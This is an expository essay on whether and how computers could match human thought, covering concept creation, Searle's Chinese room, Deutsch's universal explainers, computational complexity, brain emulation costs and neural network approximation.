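Someone who thinks only about placing dominoes can try one arrangement after another, but each failure reveals almost nothing about the rest. Colouring the squares as on a chessboard shows that the task is impossible. Neighbouring squares have different colours, so every domino covers one square of each colour, and 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. But the two missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

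Asvin G. calls colouring an *explicit concept* because it makes counting colours available as a new step. An *implicit concept* only changes which of the available steps the searcher tries first. AlphaGo's trained preferences for certain moves are implicit concepts. He argues that getting better at choosing where to put dominoes would never lead to the idea of colouring.

A computer could settle this puzzle without the colouring argument, because a chessboard has only finitely many arrangements of dominoes to try. But it would have to start again for a board with ten squares on each side, and it could never finish checking boards of every size. The colouring argument works for all boards with an even number of squares on each side.

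A program could also find the colouring. We can number the rows and columns from 1 to 8 and let the program try simple rules for dividing the squares into two groups, looking for a rule under which every domino covers one square from each group.

| Squares in the first group | Horizontal domino | Vertical domino |
|---|---|---|
| Even row number | Both squares from the same group | One square from each |
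| Even column number | One square from each | Both squares from the same group |
| Even total of row and column numbers | One square from each | One square from each |

The third rule, which is the usual chessboard colouring, succeeds. The missing corners are in row 1, column 1 and row 8, column 8. Their row and column numbers add up to 2 and 16 respectively, so both corners come from the first group, and the program only has to count the squares left in each group.

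A critic could object that the programmer did most of the work by telling the program to look for groups of this kind. That is a fair description of this program, but Asvin G. thinks that a mathematician also starts with general advice, which is to look for some unchanging feature that explains why every attempt fails. The mathematician still has to find the particular feature, as the program does. The example also shows that a program can reach a concept that is missing from one vocabulary. Colouring is missing from the language of domino placements, but it is easy to define in the language of arithmetic. Harder problems have a vast number of possible definitions, and the difficulty is again to select the ones worth keeping.

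Some of Asvin G.'s standards for a good concept could guide that selection. A good concept makes each step of a search more informative, helps with a whole family of problems, and may open up new questions. His example is the puzzle of whether anyone could walk around the city of Königsberg and cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. Leonhard Euler noticed that a walker who enters an area of land must also leave it, so every area except the first and last needs an even number of bridges. All four areas had an odd number, so there was no such walk. Euler's way of counting connections answers the same question for any network, and it led to questions about networks that nobody could have asked in terms of bridges.

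Asvin G. suggests several ways machines might learn to create explicit concepts. A program could notice that the same structure keeps appearing in different proofs and turn it into a definition. Researchers could try to extract the implicit concepts inside a neural network and express them as definitions. Most ambitiously, a program could design new systems of axioms and judge them by how much mathematics they make possible. He presents these as research programmes rather than working methods. Whether present systems already create concepts is a separate empirical question.

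He also suspects that machines would need fewer concepts than people, who rely on concepts because they calculate slowly and can keep only a few things in mind. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, they used new ideas to reduce infinitely many maps to 1,482 cases, and a computer spent over a thousand hours checking them. A mathematician without a computer would have needed more ideas to reduce the number of cases further. A machine with far more computing power might prove the same theorem from cruder ideas by checking more cases, without inventing the concepts that a person would have needed.

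## Does the same information processing bring the same understanding?

A mathematician can check every line of a computer's proof and still not understand why the theorem is true. This doesn't show whether the computer could understand it. Searle argued that no computer understands anything merely by running a program, even if its answers are as good as a person's. Deutsch thinks that a machine able to invent as people do would also understand as people do, and that no mind could understand something that people can't.

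### The Chinese room

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) begins with programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, readers will say no, although the answer isn't in the story. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, because they contained general information about what happens in restaurants.

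Searle used the name "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands such stories. To test it, he imagined doing the computer's job himself:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing. They contain information about restaurants, a story and some questions, but he doesn't know this.
2. He has a set of rules in English. They identify the Chinese characters only by their shapes, and specify which characters to write in response to which others.
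3. He follows the rules and passes the resulting characters out of the room.
4. The rules are so good, and he becomes so skilled at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

Searle still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. If the people outside also give him stories in English, his English answers will be no better than his Chinese ones, but he will know what they are about. He has everything the program would give a computer, so he concluded that the computer would not understand Chinese either. Philosophers call the missing property *intentionality*, or being about something.

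Searle argued that running the right program is not enough to make a machine think. He still accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines, and he accepted that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think too.

### Is anything in the room able to understand?

According to the systems reply, Searle doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that does. The system also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of characters. Searle answered that he could memorise everything, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system, he argued, but still wouldn't understand Chinese.

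But a whole can have abilities that its parts lack, as a brain does. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) accepts that the system in Searle's Chinese room could understand Chinese even if the man in it does not. But it credits Searle with setting the task of explaining how a system could understand Chinese when the part that handles the symbols does not.

Having Searle memorise the rules does not settle the matter either. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the philosopher David Cole imagines people asking the room in Chinese how tall it is, where it lives and what it had for breakfast. The answers would not describe Searle's height, home or breakfast. If any mind understood the questions, it would not be Searle's, even if he was running the program in his head, so his own failure to understand them would not show that no mind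 did.

Searle had considered a second, Chinese-speaking subsystem inside him. He objected that it would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", and that his critics were assuming that it understood. This is fair, but Searle also assumed that following such rules could never amount to understanding. His example shows that someone can carry out a program without understanding what it is about, but it doesn't rule out that something else in the room does understand.

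The symbols in the room have no connection with hamburgers. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared this to learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The robot reply is that a computer might understand if it controlled a robot with a camera and arms, so that it could see hamburgers and pick them up. Searle replied that the camera would only supply more symbols. A man inside the robot could process them without knowing that some came from a camera and that others moved the arms. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this shows only that a man shuffling symbols is the wrong kind of link between a robot and the world, and that other links might work.

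Another reply matters more for the argument from physics, because it involves a program that simulates every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined a man operating a system of water pipes, with one connection for each junction between nerve cells. The system would produce the right answers, but he thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understood Chinese. In his view, such a simulation reproduces the pattern of firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding.

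Suppose instead that surgeons replace a woman's nerve cells one at a time with chips that respond to signals in exactly the same way. Zenon Pylyshyn, another cognitive scientist, wrote that on Searle's view she would apparently go on speaking just as before but eventually stop meaning anything by it. Because her speech would be unaffected, she would never report a change. Chalmers finds it implausible that the replacement would remove a basic mental property. Searle could insist that it would, but he did not identify the causal powers that the chips would lack, so nobody can test for them.

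Searle later argued more generally that a program alone is not enough for a mind, because programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and form alone is not enough for content. Chalmers parodied this by arguing that a recipe is purely formal and form is not enough for crumbliness, so nobody can make a crumbly cake by following a recipe. A recipe alone makes no cake, but following one is a physical process with physical results, and so is running a program. Searle's conclusion therefore doesn't automatically extend to running programs, though the parody doesn't show that any of them understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers have reached no consensus on the Chinese room.

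### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle argued against strong AI that we have no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand than to expect a simulated storm to make anyone wet. But some simulations produce the same thing as the original. A program that simulates a clerk multiplying 4 by 37 gives 148, just as the clerk would.

| Process | What the original produces | What a computer simulation produces |
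|---|---|---|
| Rainstorm | Water | A description of where water would fall |
| Making milk | Milk | A description of milk |
| Multiplying 4 by 37 | The answer 148 | The answer 148 |
| Choosing a chess move | A move | A move |
| Designing a valve | A drawing | A drawing |
| Making a valve | A metal valve | A description of a metal valve |

Chalmers has proposed that a simulation of something is the real thing if being that thing depends only on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. Rain has to be made of water, so a simulated storm is not a real storm. Calculating seems to depend only on how the parts affect one another, so a simulated calculation would be a real one. Searle and Chalmers disagree about whether the same is true of understanding.

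Some philosophers deny that computers even calculate. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, people who think computers only simulate thought also think they only do "as-if" calculation. Fred Dretske held that adding machines don't literally add, because we do the adding by using them. Searle granted that his desk adding machine had "calculating capacities", but denied that it understood anything. On all of these views, a machine can still produce the right answer to 4 times 37.

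*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that people could ask the Chinese room, in Chinese, to multiply any numbers they liked. A lookup table could answer all the questions asked in a lifetime, but rules that worked for numbers of any size would have to include a method of multiplying. Searle could follow these rules to multiply two numbers that nobody had multiplied before, without knowing that he was doing arithmetic.

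If a computer simulates an engineer who invents a valve, the simulated valve cannot hold back real water, but her drawing of it is as useful as any other. Similarly, in 1948 Turing wrote a chess program for a person to carry out on paper. The person did not need to know the rules of chess, or even that the symbols stood for moves, but the moves would be valid in a real game.

Searle can therefore accept that a program could produce every output a person can, and still deny that it understands. His thought experiment begins by supposing that a program could answer questions as well as a native speaker. The universality argument, as a claim about matching a person's outputs, is compatible with his argument about the room.

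Searle would object to using the phrase "information processing" without defining it. If it implies that the processor knows what the information is about, he denies that computers do it merely by running programs. If it means only turning inputs into outputs, then stomachs, thermostats and hurricanes do it too. The universality argument uses the phrase in the second sense, so his objection doesn't refute its conclusion. But that conclusion alone doesn't show that the computer would know what its answers meant.

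Searle faces a difficulty if a machine could do all this without understanding. Natural selection acts on what animals do, so it could not favour real understanding over a perfect imitation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Searle could answer that understanding did not have to be favoured over imitation to evolve, because it is how brains produce intelligent behaviour. Understanding would then be one way to invent a valve, but perhaps not the only way.

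### Universal explainers

Understanding can also mean grasping explanatory connections, which is easier to detect from outside. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) notes that philosophers of knowledge increasingly describe understanding this way, rather than as merely having true beliefs. An engineer may correctly believe that a valve cracked at high pressure. If she understands why, she can also work out whether a thicker valve would crack. Deutsch is mainly concerned with this ability to explain.

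In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argued that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that can be understood. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied that our brains can already perform every kind of computation, and that computers can supply any speed or memory we lack. He argued that claiming something would still be beyond us amounts to claiming that the world cannot be explained, which he considered no better than believing in the supernatural.

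Deutsch guessed that every true artificial intelligence would be an explainer of the same kind. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he concluded that human brains can think anything that an AGI can, apart from differences in speed and memory that technology can remove. If he is right, an AGI might reach an idea sooner than a person, but it could not be as far beyond us as we are beyond insects. The universality argument implies that some program could match a person, but it leaves open whether another program could understand things that no person ever could.

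A universal computer runs the programs it is given, whereas a universal explainer has to create explanations that nobody has supplied. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch thinks that people do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and that they revise their goals in the same way. He contrasts this with chess programs, which have improved by narrowing their search more and more to moves likely to achieve a fixed goal. An AGI could decide in the middle of a game to play for the most interesting position instead, or invent a new game.

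### Objections to a common ceiling

Critics object that Deutsch argues by analogy from computing to explaining. He argued in 2019 that all thinking is computation, that any universal computer can emulate any other, and that a brain can therefore think whatever an AGI can. But emulating a thinker is not the same as understanding its thoughts. Suppose an AGI discovered a theory that nobody could follow, and a clerk worked through the AGI's program with pencil and paper. The clerk would eventually write down the theory, but might understand it no better than Searle understood the Chinese stories. The Chinese room is therefore a more serious problem for Deutsch's 2019 argument than for the universality argument.

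Deutsch's defenders reply that he does not treat the two kinds of universality as the same. They can appeal instead to his claim that the world is explicable. But this claim gives less support to the idea that all minds have the same limit on what they can understand, because the world might be explicable to some minds and not to ours.

Critics also object that a universal machine has unlimited memory, whereas a brain does not. They add that nobody can wipe a brain and load a different program, so built-in features of human language or perception might prevent us from ever understanding some ideas. Defenders answer that we can make more memory whenever we need it. Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. Critics respond that paper can store a long calculation, but nobody understands an explanation until they can hold enough of it in mind to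 reason with it. One critic concedes that a person might come to understand anything if engineers gradually extended their brain. That claim is weaker than Deutsch's, because the extended person might be unable to explain the new ideas to anyone with an ordinary brain.

Critics also question whether the ability to explain must be all or nothing. Many people cannot follow the theory of relativity even when somebody explains it to them, and very few could have discovered it. There might be explainers, possibly including people, who can produce some explanations but not others.

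Deutsch does not accept that animals have a small amount of the same ability. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School, he cites research suggesting that apes learn useful behaviours from one another without understanding what they are for. He also thinks our ancestors were able to innovate for hundreds of thousands of years but hardly ever did, because their cultures suppressed new ideas. This suggests that someone who fails to explain something that others can explain may still have the ability. But a defender of his view could say this about any failure, so it is hard to see what evidence could show that people have a limit.

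### Does a working blueprint need a maker who understands it?

Evolution produced the valves of the human heart without understanding anything, so a design can work even if nothing that contributed to it understood why. Searle's argument is compatible with computers producing such designs too. The man in his Chinese room could pass out a blueprint for a new heart valve without knowing that it was a valve.

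Deutsch can agree about a single blueprint. He wrote in 2019 that no program yet had any idea what it was doing or why, but he accepted that such programs could be good at fixed tasks. On his account, a program without explanations might find a better valve once told what to look for, but only an explainer could be relied on to question the task itself, perhaps by asking whether the pump needed a valve at all.

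Explanations also matter when a design fails. If the valve cracks, the engineer can suggest why, propose a test and use the result to choose another alloy. A program that matched all her outputs would have to do this just as well, even when the fault was new to everyone. The universality argument therefore covers explanatory understanding, as far as it affects what the engineer says and draws. The program might still lack understanding in Searle's sense, even though it would produce the same explanations and designs.

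## How much time and memory would the guaranteed program need?

The finiteness argument guarantees that some program would match everything a person says in a lifetime, because a program could look up the right replies in a table. But even a tiny part of that table would not fit in the universe.

### The size of the table

Suppose a program only has to answer one typed message of 60 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 20,000 words. There are 20,000 choices for the first word, 20,000 for the second, and so on, so the table needs 20,000⁶⁰ entries, or about 10²⁵⁸ (1 followed by 258 zeros). The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if each atom could store one entry, storing the table would take the atoms of about 10¹⁷⁸ universes.

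Most of these messages are nonsense, such as the word "valve" repeated 60 times, but removing the nonsense still leaves too many. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10⁶⁰ messages, and the Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms.

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine of this kind that stored every sensible conversation of a certain length. He used it to argue that a machine could pass Turing's test without being intelligent. The machine's size did not matter to his argument, which required only that it be possible in principle.

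A lookup table saves calculation by using more memory. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (Šekrst and Skansi, 2021) gives the example of a child multiplying 771 by 81. She knows by heart that 7 times 8 is 56, and uses a few rules for the rest. A child who had memorised all 810,000 products of two three-digit numbers could give any of them without calculating.

### Polynomial and exponential growth

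Each extra word in the message makes the table 20,000 times as large. Computer scientists call this exponential growth. They call growth polynomial when the time or memory a method needs for a problem of size n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. For example, long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. The table below compares the two kinds of growth for a computer that does a billion steps a second.

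| Size of problem, n | Time for n² steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 millionths of a second | 1 millionth of a second |
| 50 | 2.5 millionths of a second | 13 days |
| 100 | 10 millionths of a second | 40 trillion years |
| 1,000 | A thousandth of a second | About 10²⁸⁴ years |

Faster computers help little with exponential growth. If a method takes n² steps for a problem of size n, a computer a thousand times as fast could solve problems about 32 times as large in the same time. If the method takes 2ⁿ steps, the faster computer could only increase n by about ten.

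A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a polynomial number of steps, which is a rough guide to what is feasible. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, admits that an exponential method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be much faster in practice than a polynomial one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps. But such cases are rare, and programmers usually find polynomial methods quick and exponential ones slow.

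### Searching through all programs

Instead of storing every answer, a computer could search for a short program that produces the answer it needs. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a way to do this for any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A program is a string of bits, so a computer can try all programs, as *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains. In outline, the method works like this:

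1. Choose a time limit of t steps, starting with a small number.
2. Run every program for t divided by 2ᴸ steps, where L is the program's length in bits. A 3-bit program gets an eighth of t, and a 10-bit program gets about a thousandth. Programs too long to get a single step have to wait for a later round.
3. Check anything that a program prints, and stop if it is a solution.
4. Otherwise, double t and start again.

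Suppose some program of L bits would solve the problem in T steps. Its turn is long enough for it to finish once t reaches about 2ᴸ × T. Because t doubles each round, all the earlier rounds together take about as long as the last one. The whole search therefore takes at most a small constant times 2ᴸ × T steps, plus the time spent checking.

The guarantee holds even if nobody knows how to solve the problem. The factor 2ᴸ stays the same however large the problem is, so for large enough problems Levin's method takes less time than any method whose running time grows faster than that of the best program. But the factor is enormous for any program of useful length.

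If L = 100, about twelve characters of text, and the program would solve the problem in one second on its own, the search could take about 10³⁰ seconds, or roughly three trillion times the age of the universe. If L = 1,000, about two lines of text, it could take 10³⁰¹ seconds. A one-year search would be guaranteed to find a one-second program only if the program was no longer than about 25 bits, or three characters. A computer a million times as fast would raise this limit to 45 bits. For a program of ten billion bits, the lowest estimate Turing quoted for the brain's storage, the search could take longer than the program by a factor with three billion digits.

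Marcus Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* shows how to replace the factor of 2ᴸ with a factor of about 5. His method also searches for proofs that one program gives the same answers as another within a certain time. As Jürgen Schmidhuber points out in *The New AI*, this search adds a delay that doesn't grow with the problem but may be huge.

Levin's method is also harder to apply to invention, because it needs a quick way to check each candidate solution. A computer can check a proof quickly, but there is generally no quick way to check whether a new valve design works, and the search would produce an astronomical number of designs.

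### Checking and finding

Šekrst and Skansi describe a conference with 400 philosophers and rooms for only 100. The organisers have a list of pairs who refuse to attend together, and must choose 100 people with no such pair among them. A computer can check a proposed group almost instantly, because 100 people make only 4,950 pairs. But the obvious way to find a group is to try them all, and Šekrst and Skansi's formula gives about 2 × 10⁹⁶ possible groups. At a billion billion groups a second, that would take 7 × 10⁷⁰ years. They mistakenly put the number of groups at 3 × 10²⁷, which a fast supercomputer could work through in about 30 years.

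P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, whether or not it can find one. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nobody knows whether the reverse is true, but nearly all specialists assume it is not. The conference problem is one of the hardest problems in NP, which are called NP-complete. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

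In 1956 Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about the problem of deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. Trying every possible proof always settles this, but for n = 1,000 it would take longer than the stars will last. Gödel asked whether a machine might need only about n or n² steps. If so, he wrote, machines could replace mathematicians' mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. His question is close to asking whether P equals NP. If P did equal NP, and the method were fast in practice, a computer could find any proof of reasonable length about as easily as it checks one.

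Even if P does not equal NP, that doesn't mean people can do something computers can't. Aaronson stresses that the problems computer scientists call intractable seem to be at least as hard for people. For example, factoring a whole number (finding the primes that multiply to give it) is in NP, but nobody can factor a thousand-digit number in their head.

People may still be better at special cases that have a pattern. To show that 1,001 pigeons cannot fit into 1,000 holes with at most one in each, a person only has to count. Aaronson notes that standard programs for solving logical puzzles will try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps. The gap is like the one between placing dominoes and colouring the chessboard. But a program can be written to count, so the example only shows a weakness of certain methods. To use such cases against computers, a critic has to identify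 patterns that people can notice but no efficient program could.

### What quantum computers change

A quantum computer can be much faster for some problems. The best known method for factoring an n-digit number on an ordinary computer takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n steps. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum method that takes only a polynomial number of steps. But factoring is probably not NP-complete, so his method does not solve the conference problem.

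For problems without useful structure, the best quantum search takes about the square root of the number of steps needed to try every possibility. Searching the 2 × 10⁹⁶ possible groups of philosophers would still take about 10⁴⁸ steps, which is far too many to carry out.

None of this enlarges the set of computable functions, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, though sometimes exponentially more slowly.

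### Why the cost matters to philosophy

Aaronson argues that differences this large in time and memory are differences in kind, like that between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book, though philosophers often treat them as practical details. His example is the largest prime known when he was writing, 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1" also picks out exactly one number, and we can write a program that is certain to find it, but nobody would say that this larger prime is known. In his view, this is because we have a fast method for writing out the digits of the first number but none for the second.

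Aaronson applies the same reasoning to Turing's test. A finite table could pass any test of limited length, so computability theory cannot rule out a program that passes. He concludes that opponents of artificial intelligence have two options. They can accept, as Searle does, that a program might pass every test, but deny that it would really think. Or they can claim that any program able to pass would need an astronomical amount of time, memory or code, or that people would need astronomical resources to write it.

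Penrose had considered the table and replied that a computer might produce the right answers by luck, but that the odds against this were enormous. Aaronson thinks Penrose should have objected to the resources required instead. He could have conjectured that no program does much better than the table, so the resources needed grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Unlike the claim that no program exists, this conjecture is consistent with the table. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for it. He also thinks nobody could prove it with present mathematics, since even the question of whether P equals NP is still open.

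Some philosophers think that the time and memory a program needs also bear on whether it understands. A program that conversed well and fitted inside a real computer could not store every possible reply, so to explain its success we would probably have to suppose that it represented concepts and could learn and reason. Šekrst and Skansi go further and say that a giant table computes without solving anything. Aaronson finds the idea interesting but declines to endorse it. Efficiency is good evidence that a program contains more than a list of answers, but Searle would deny that the program understood its answers, however compact it was.

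### Simulating a brain

The argument from physics suggests a program that needs far fewer computing resources than the table. Simulating a brain for two minutes takes twice as many steps as for one, so the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the conversation. If such a simulation worked on an ordinary computer, the exponential conjecture would be false. The simulation might still need a great deal of time and memory, depending on how much detail it had to include.

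Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated the computing power and memory needed to emulate a brain at eleven levels of detail. They said that a brain might be computable in principle but not feasible to compute in practice. The table below gives their figures for a human brain running at normal speed. A terabyte is a trillion bytes, and a byte is eight bits.

| Level of detail | What the program keeps track of | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
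|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of nerve cells | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Each cell's firing and each connection | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Currents and voltages in parts of cells | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules as well | 1 million | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins as well | 10 million | 10²⁶ |
| 8 | The states of groups of proteins | 100 million | 10²⁷ |
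| 9 | Where those groups are within the cell | 1 billion | 10³⁰ |
| 10 | Every single molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

Sandberg and Bostrom gave no processing estimates for levels 1 and 2, which describe whole regions of the brain, or for level 11, which describes quantum interactions. They got the level 3 figure by assuming that the program updates 10 trillion connections a hundred times a second, using one operation per update. The other figures are just as rough. Multiplying the quantities they list for level 4 gives 10¹⁹, ten times the total they state.

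Most experts at a 2007 workshop expected that something between level 4 and level 6 would be enough. This assumes that details below some level don't matter. Computers have such a level, since a program can imitate another machine's logic without modelling the currents in its circuits. If the brain has no such level, the program might have to model molecules, which would take 10⁴³ operations a second, far more than any computer people could build could perform.

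A program doesn't have to imitate every nerve cell to do what a person does, so the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how much computing would be enough to perform the same tasks. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

- Work out what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. If 10¹⁵ connections each passed on one signal a second, for example, and each signal took between one and a hundred operations to model, the total would be between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ operations a second.
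- Take a part of the brain whose job computers can already roughly do, such as part of the visual system, and scale up to the whole brain.
- Use the energy that the brain consumes and the laws of physics to set an upper limit.
- Use the amount of communication inside the brain as a guide. Carlsmith discussed this only briefly.

He relied most on the first method, which gave estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ would be needed. He stressed that the science was far from settled, and that all of this depended on having the right software, which might be very hard to create.

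Present hardware covers much of this range. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, which matches Carlsmith's central estimate for speed. Newer chips are faster. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can do about 10²⁰ operations a second, which is a hundred times Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for level 4 and a hundredth of their estimate for level 5. Several companies have data centres larger than that.

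A level 4 simulation would need about 1,000 H100 chips for its calculations but about 100,000 to hold its data, because each chip has only 80 gigabytes of fast memory. The chips would also have to exchange signals quickly enough to keep the simulation running. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found that memory and the connections between chips, rather than processing power, now limit simulations of mammal brains. They also report that researchers have run highly simplified models approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters of chips.

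### Missing measurements

To simulate a brain, programmers need to put in the right numbers as well as make the simulation the right size. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the lack of data a more fundamental limit than hardware. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) also names experimental data as the main barrier.

Scientists have made the most progress in mapping the brains of small animals. In 2024 they completed a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 nerve cells and about 50 million connections. To make it, they cut a brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, photographed each slice with an electron microscope, used software to trace the cells from slice to slice, and corrected the software's errors by hand.

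In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walked, cleaned its head, turned towards a smell and ate, and called this uploading a fly. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can we run a brain from a map of its connections?"), a 2026 article in the Russian newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains how much such models have to assume. In a model that Philip Shiu and his colleagues published in 2024, the map showed only which cells connect and at how many points. Other software had guessed from images of the brain whether each connection excites or inhibits. The model gave every cell the same firing threshold and timing, because nobody can measure these for each cell.

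The model still made some correct predictions. When Shiu's team switched on the simulated cells that taste sugar, activity spread to the cell that extends the fly's proboscis, as it should. The team tested other predictions by using light to activate particular cells in live flies, and some held while others failed. This is evidence that wiring explains part of what a fly does. But the map does not show how strong each connection is, how it changes with learning, or what happens when a chemical such as octopamine spreads through the brain.

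Recording brain activity would supply some of the missing numbers. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers can now record about a million cells at once in a mouse's cortex. But nobody has recorded every signal from more than 90% of the nerve cells in any animal, not even a worm with only 302 of them.

Mapping is also expensive, although the cost has fallen from about $16,500 per nerve cell for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 a cell, mapping the 86 billion cells in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Mammal cells are harder to trace. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, that imaging all 70 million cells of a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and correcting the tracing by hand would add $7–21 billion. Better software could reduce this greatly, and *State of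 Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects about $1 a cell by 2030.

Mapping a person's brain this way has the added problem of destroying it. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* describes a review by Ruohan Zhang and colleagues, who argue that what scientists can measure limits how faithful a copy of a living person's brain could be more than computing power does. The most detailed map of human brain tissue covers about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists would collect over five years, and notes doubts about whether this is feasible or useful.

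These gaps limit people's ability to find the program, not a computer's ability to run it. With the right numbers, a level 4 simulation might run in an existing data centre. The gaps also matter less to anyone trying to build an inventive machine without copying a brain.

### Twenty watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. In eighty years it uses about 14,000 kilowatt-hours, which 100,000 H100 chips would use in twelve minutes at full power. So at least one physical system can do everything a person does with information, including inventing, without astronomical resources. The brain does this without storing 10²⁵⁸ replies or trying every program in turn.

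The brain's 20 watts of power also limit how much irreversible computing it can do. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If a computer needs no more than one operation for each bit the brain erases, 7 × 10²¹ operations a second would be enough. Carlsmith used this kind of reasoning for his upper limit. He did not consider it conclusive, partly because it is not obvious how operations in a computer correspond to erasures in a brain, but he thought it unlikely that the true requirement was higher.

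The brain's low energy use is strong evidence that thinking can take few resources. It is weaker evidence that thinking can take few resources on an ordinary computer, which might be far slower than the brain if thinking depended on large quantum superpositions.

Twenty watts is also only the power needed to run a brain that already exists. Evolution took about four billion years to produce one, and each brain then needs years of learning. Aaronson points out that evolution is much more efficient than waiting for the parts to come together by chance, which would take time that grows exponentially with the number of parts. In simulations, evolution often finds good designs in a polynomial number of steps. But complexity theorists are far from being able to calculate whether four billion years is a reasonable time for evolution to produce a human brain.

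## If a suitable program exists, can it be found by learning?

Engineers who cannot copy a brain can try to train a program instead. They give the program a large set of adjustable numbers, show it examples of what people do, and change the numbers little by little until its outputs come close to the examples. Most programs of this kind are artificial neural networks. A theorem about neural networks proves that certain networks exist. It does not prove that training will find them, although it is sometimes taken to guarantee this.

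### What a large enough network can represent

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed curve, σ. If there is one layer of these units between the inputs and the outputs, the whole network is the formula

g(x) = C · σ(A · x + b)

where x is the list of inputs and A, b and C contain the adjustable numbers.

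In 1989 George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved versions of the universal approximation theorem. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) states a general version. If σ is continuous and isn't a polynomial, networks of this form can approximate any continuous function (one without sudden jumps) as closely as desired across the whole of any bounded range of inputs that includes its endpoints.

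Suppose the flow through a valve depends only on how far it is open, from 0 to 10 millimetres, and never changes by more than 2 litres a second per millimetre. If σ is a steep S-shaped curve, a unit can output almost 0 below a certain opening and almost 1 above it. Adding up the outputs of such units makes a staircase. About 100 units give a step every tenth of a millimetre, and the staircase can then match the true flow to within about 0.1 litres a second.

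But to set the step heights this way, somebody must already know the flow at a hundred openings. The network resembles the table in the finiteness argument, which also stores answers that somebody had to supply. If the flow depended on ten quantities instead of one, dividing each into a hundred parts would give 10²⁰ combinations to measure.

The theorem does not show how to find the right weights from a limited number of examples, or whether any training method would find them. The usual method is to repeatedly change each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the average error on the examples. This may get stuck at poor weights, or produce a network that fits the examples but gives wrong answers on other inputs.

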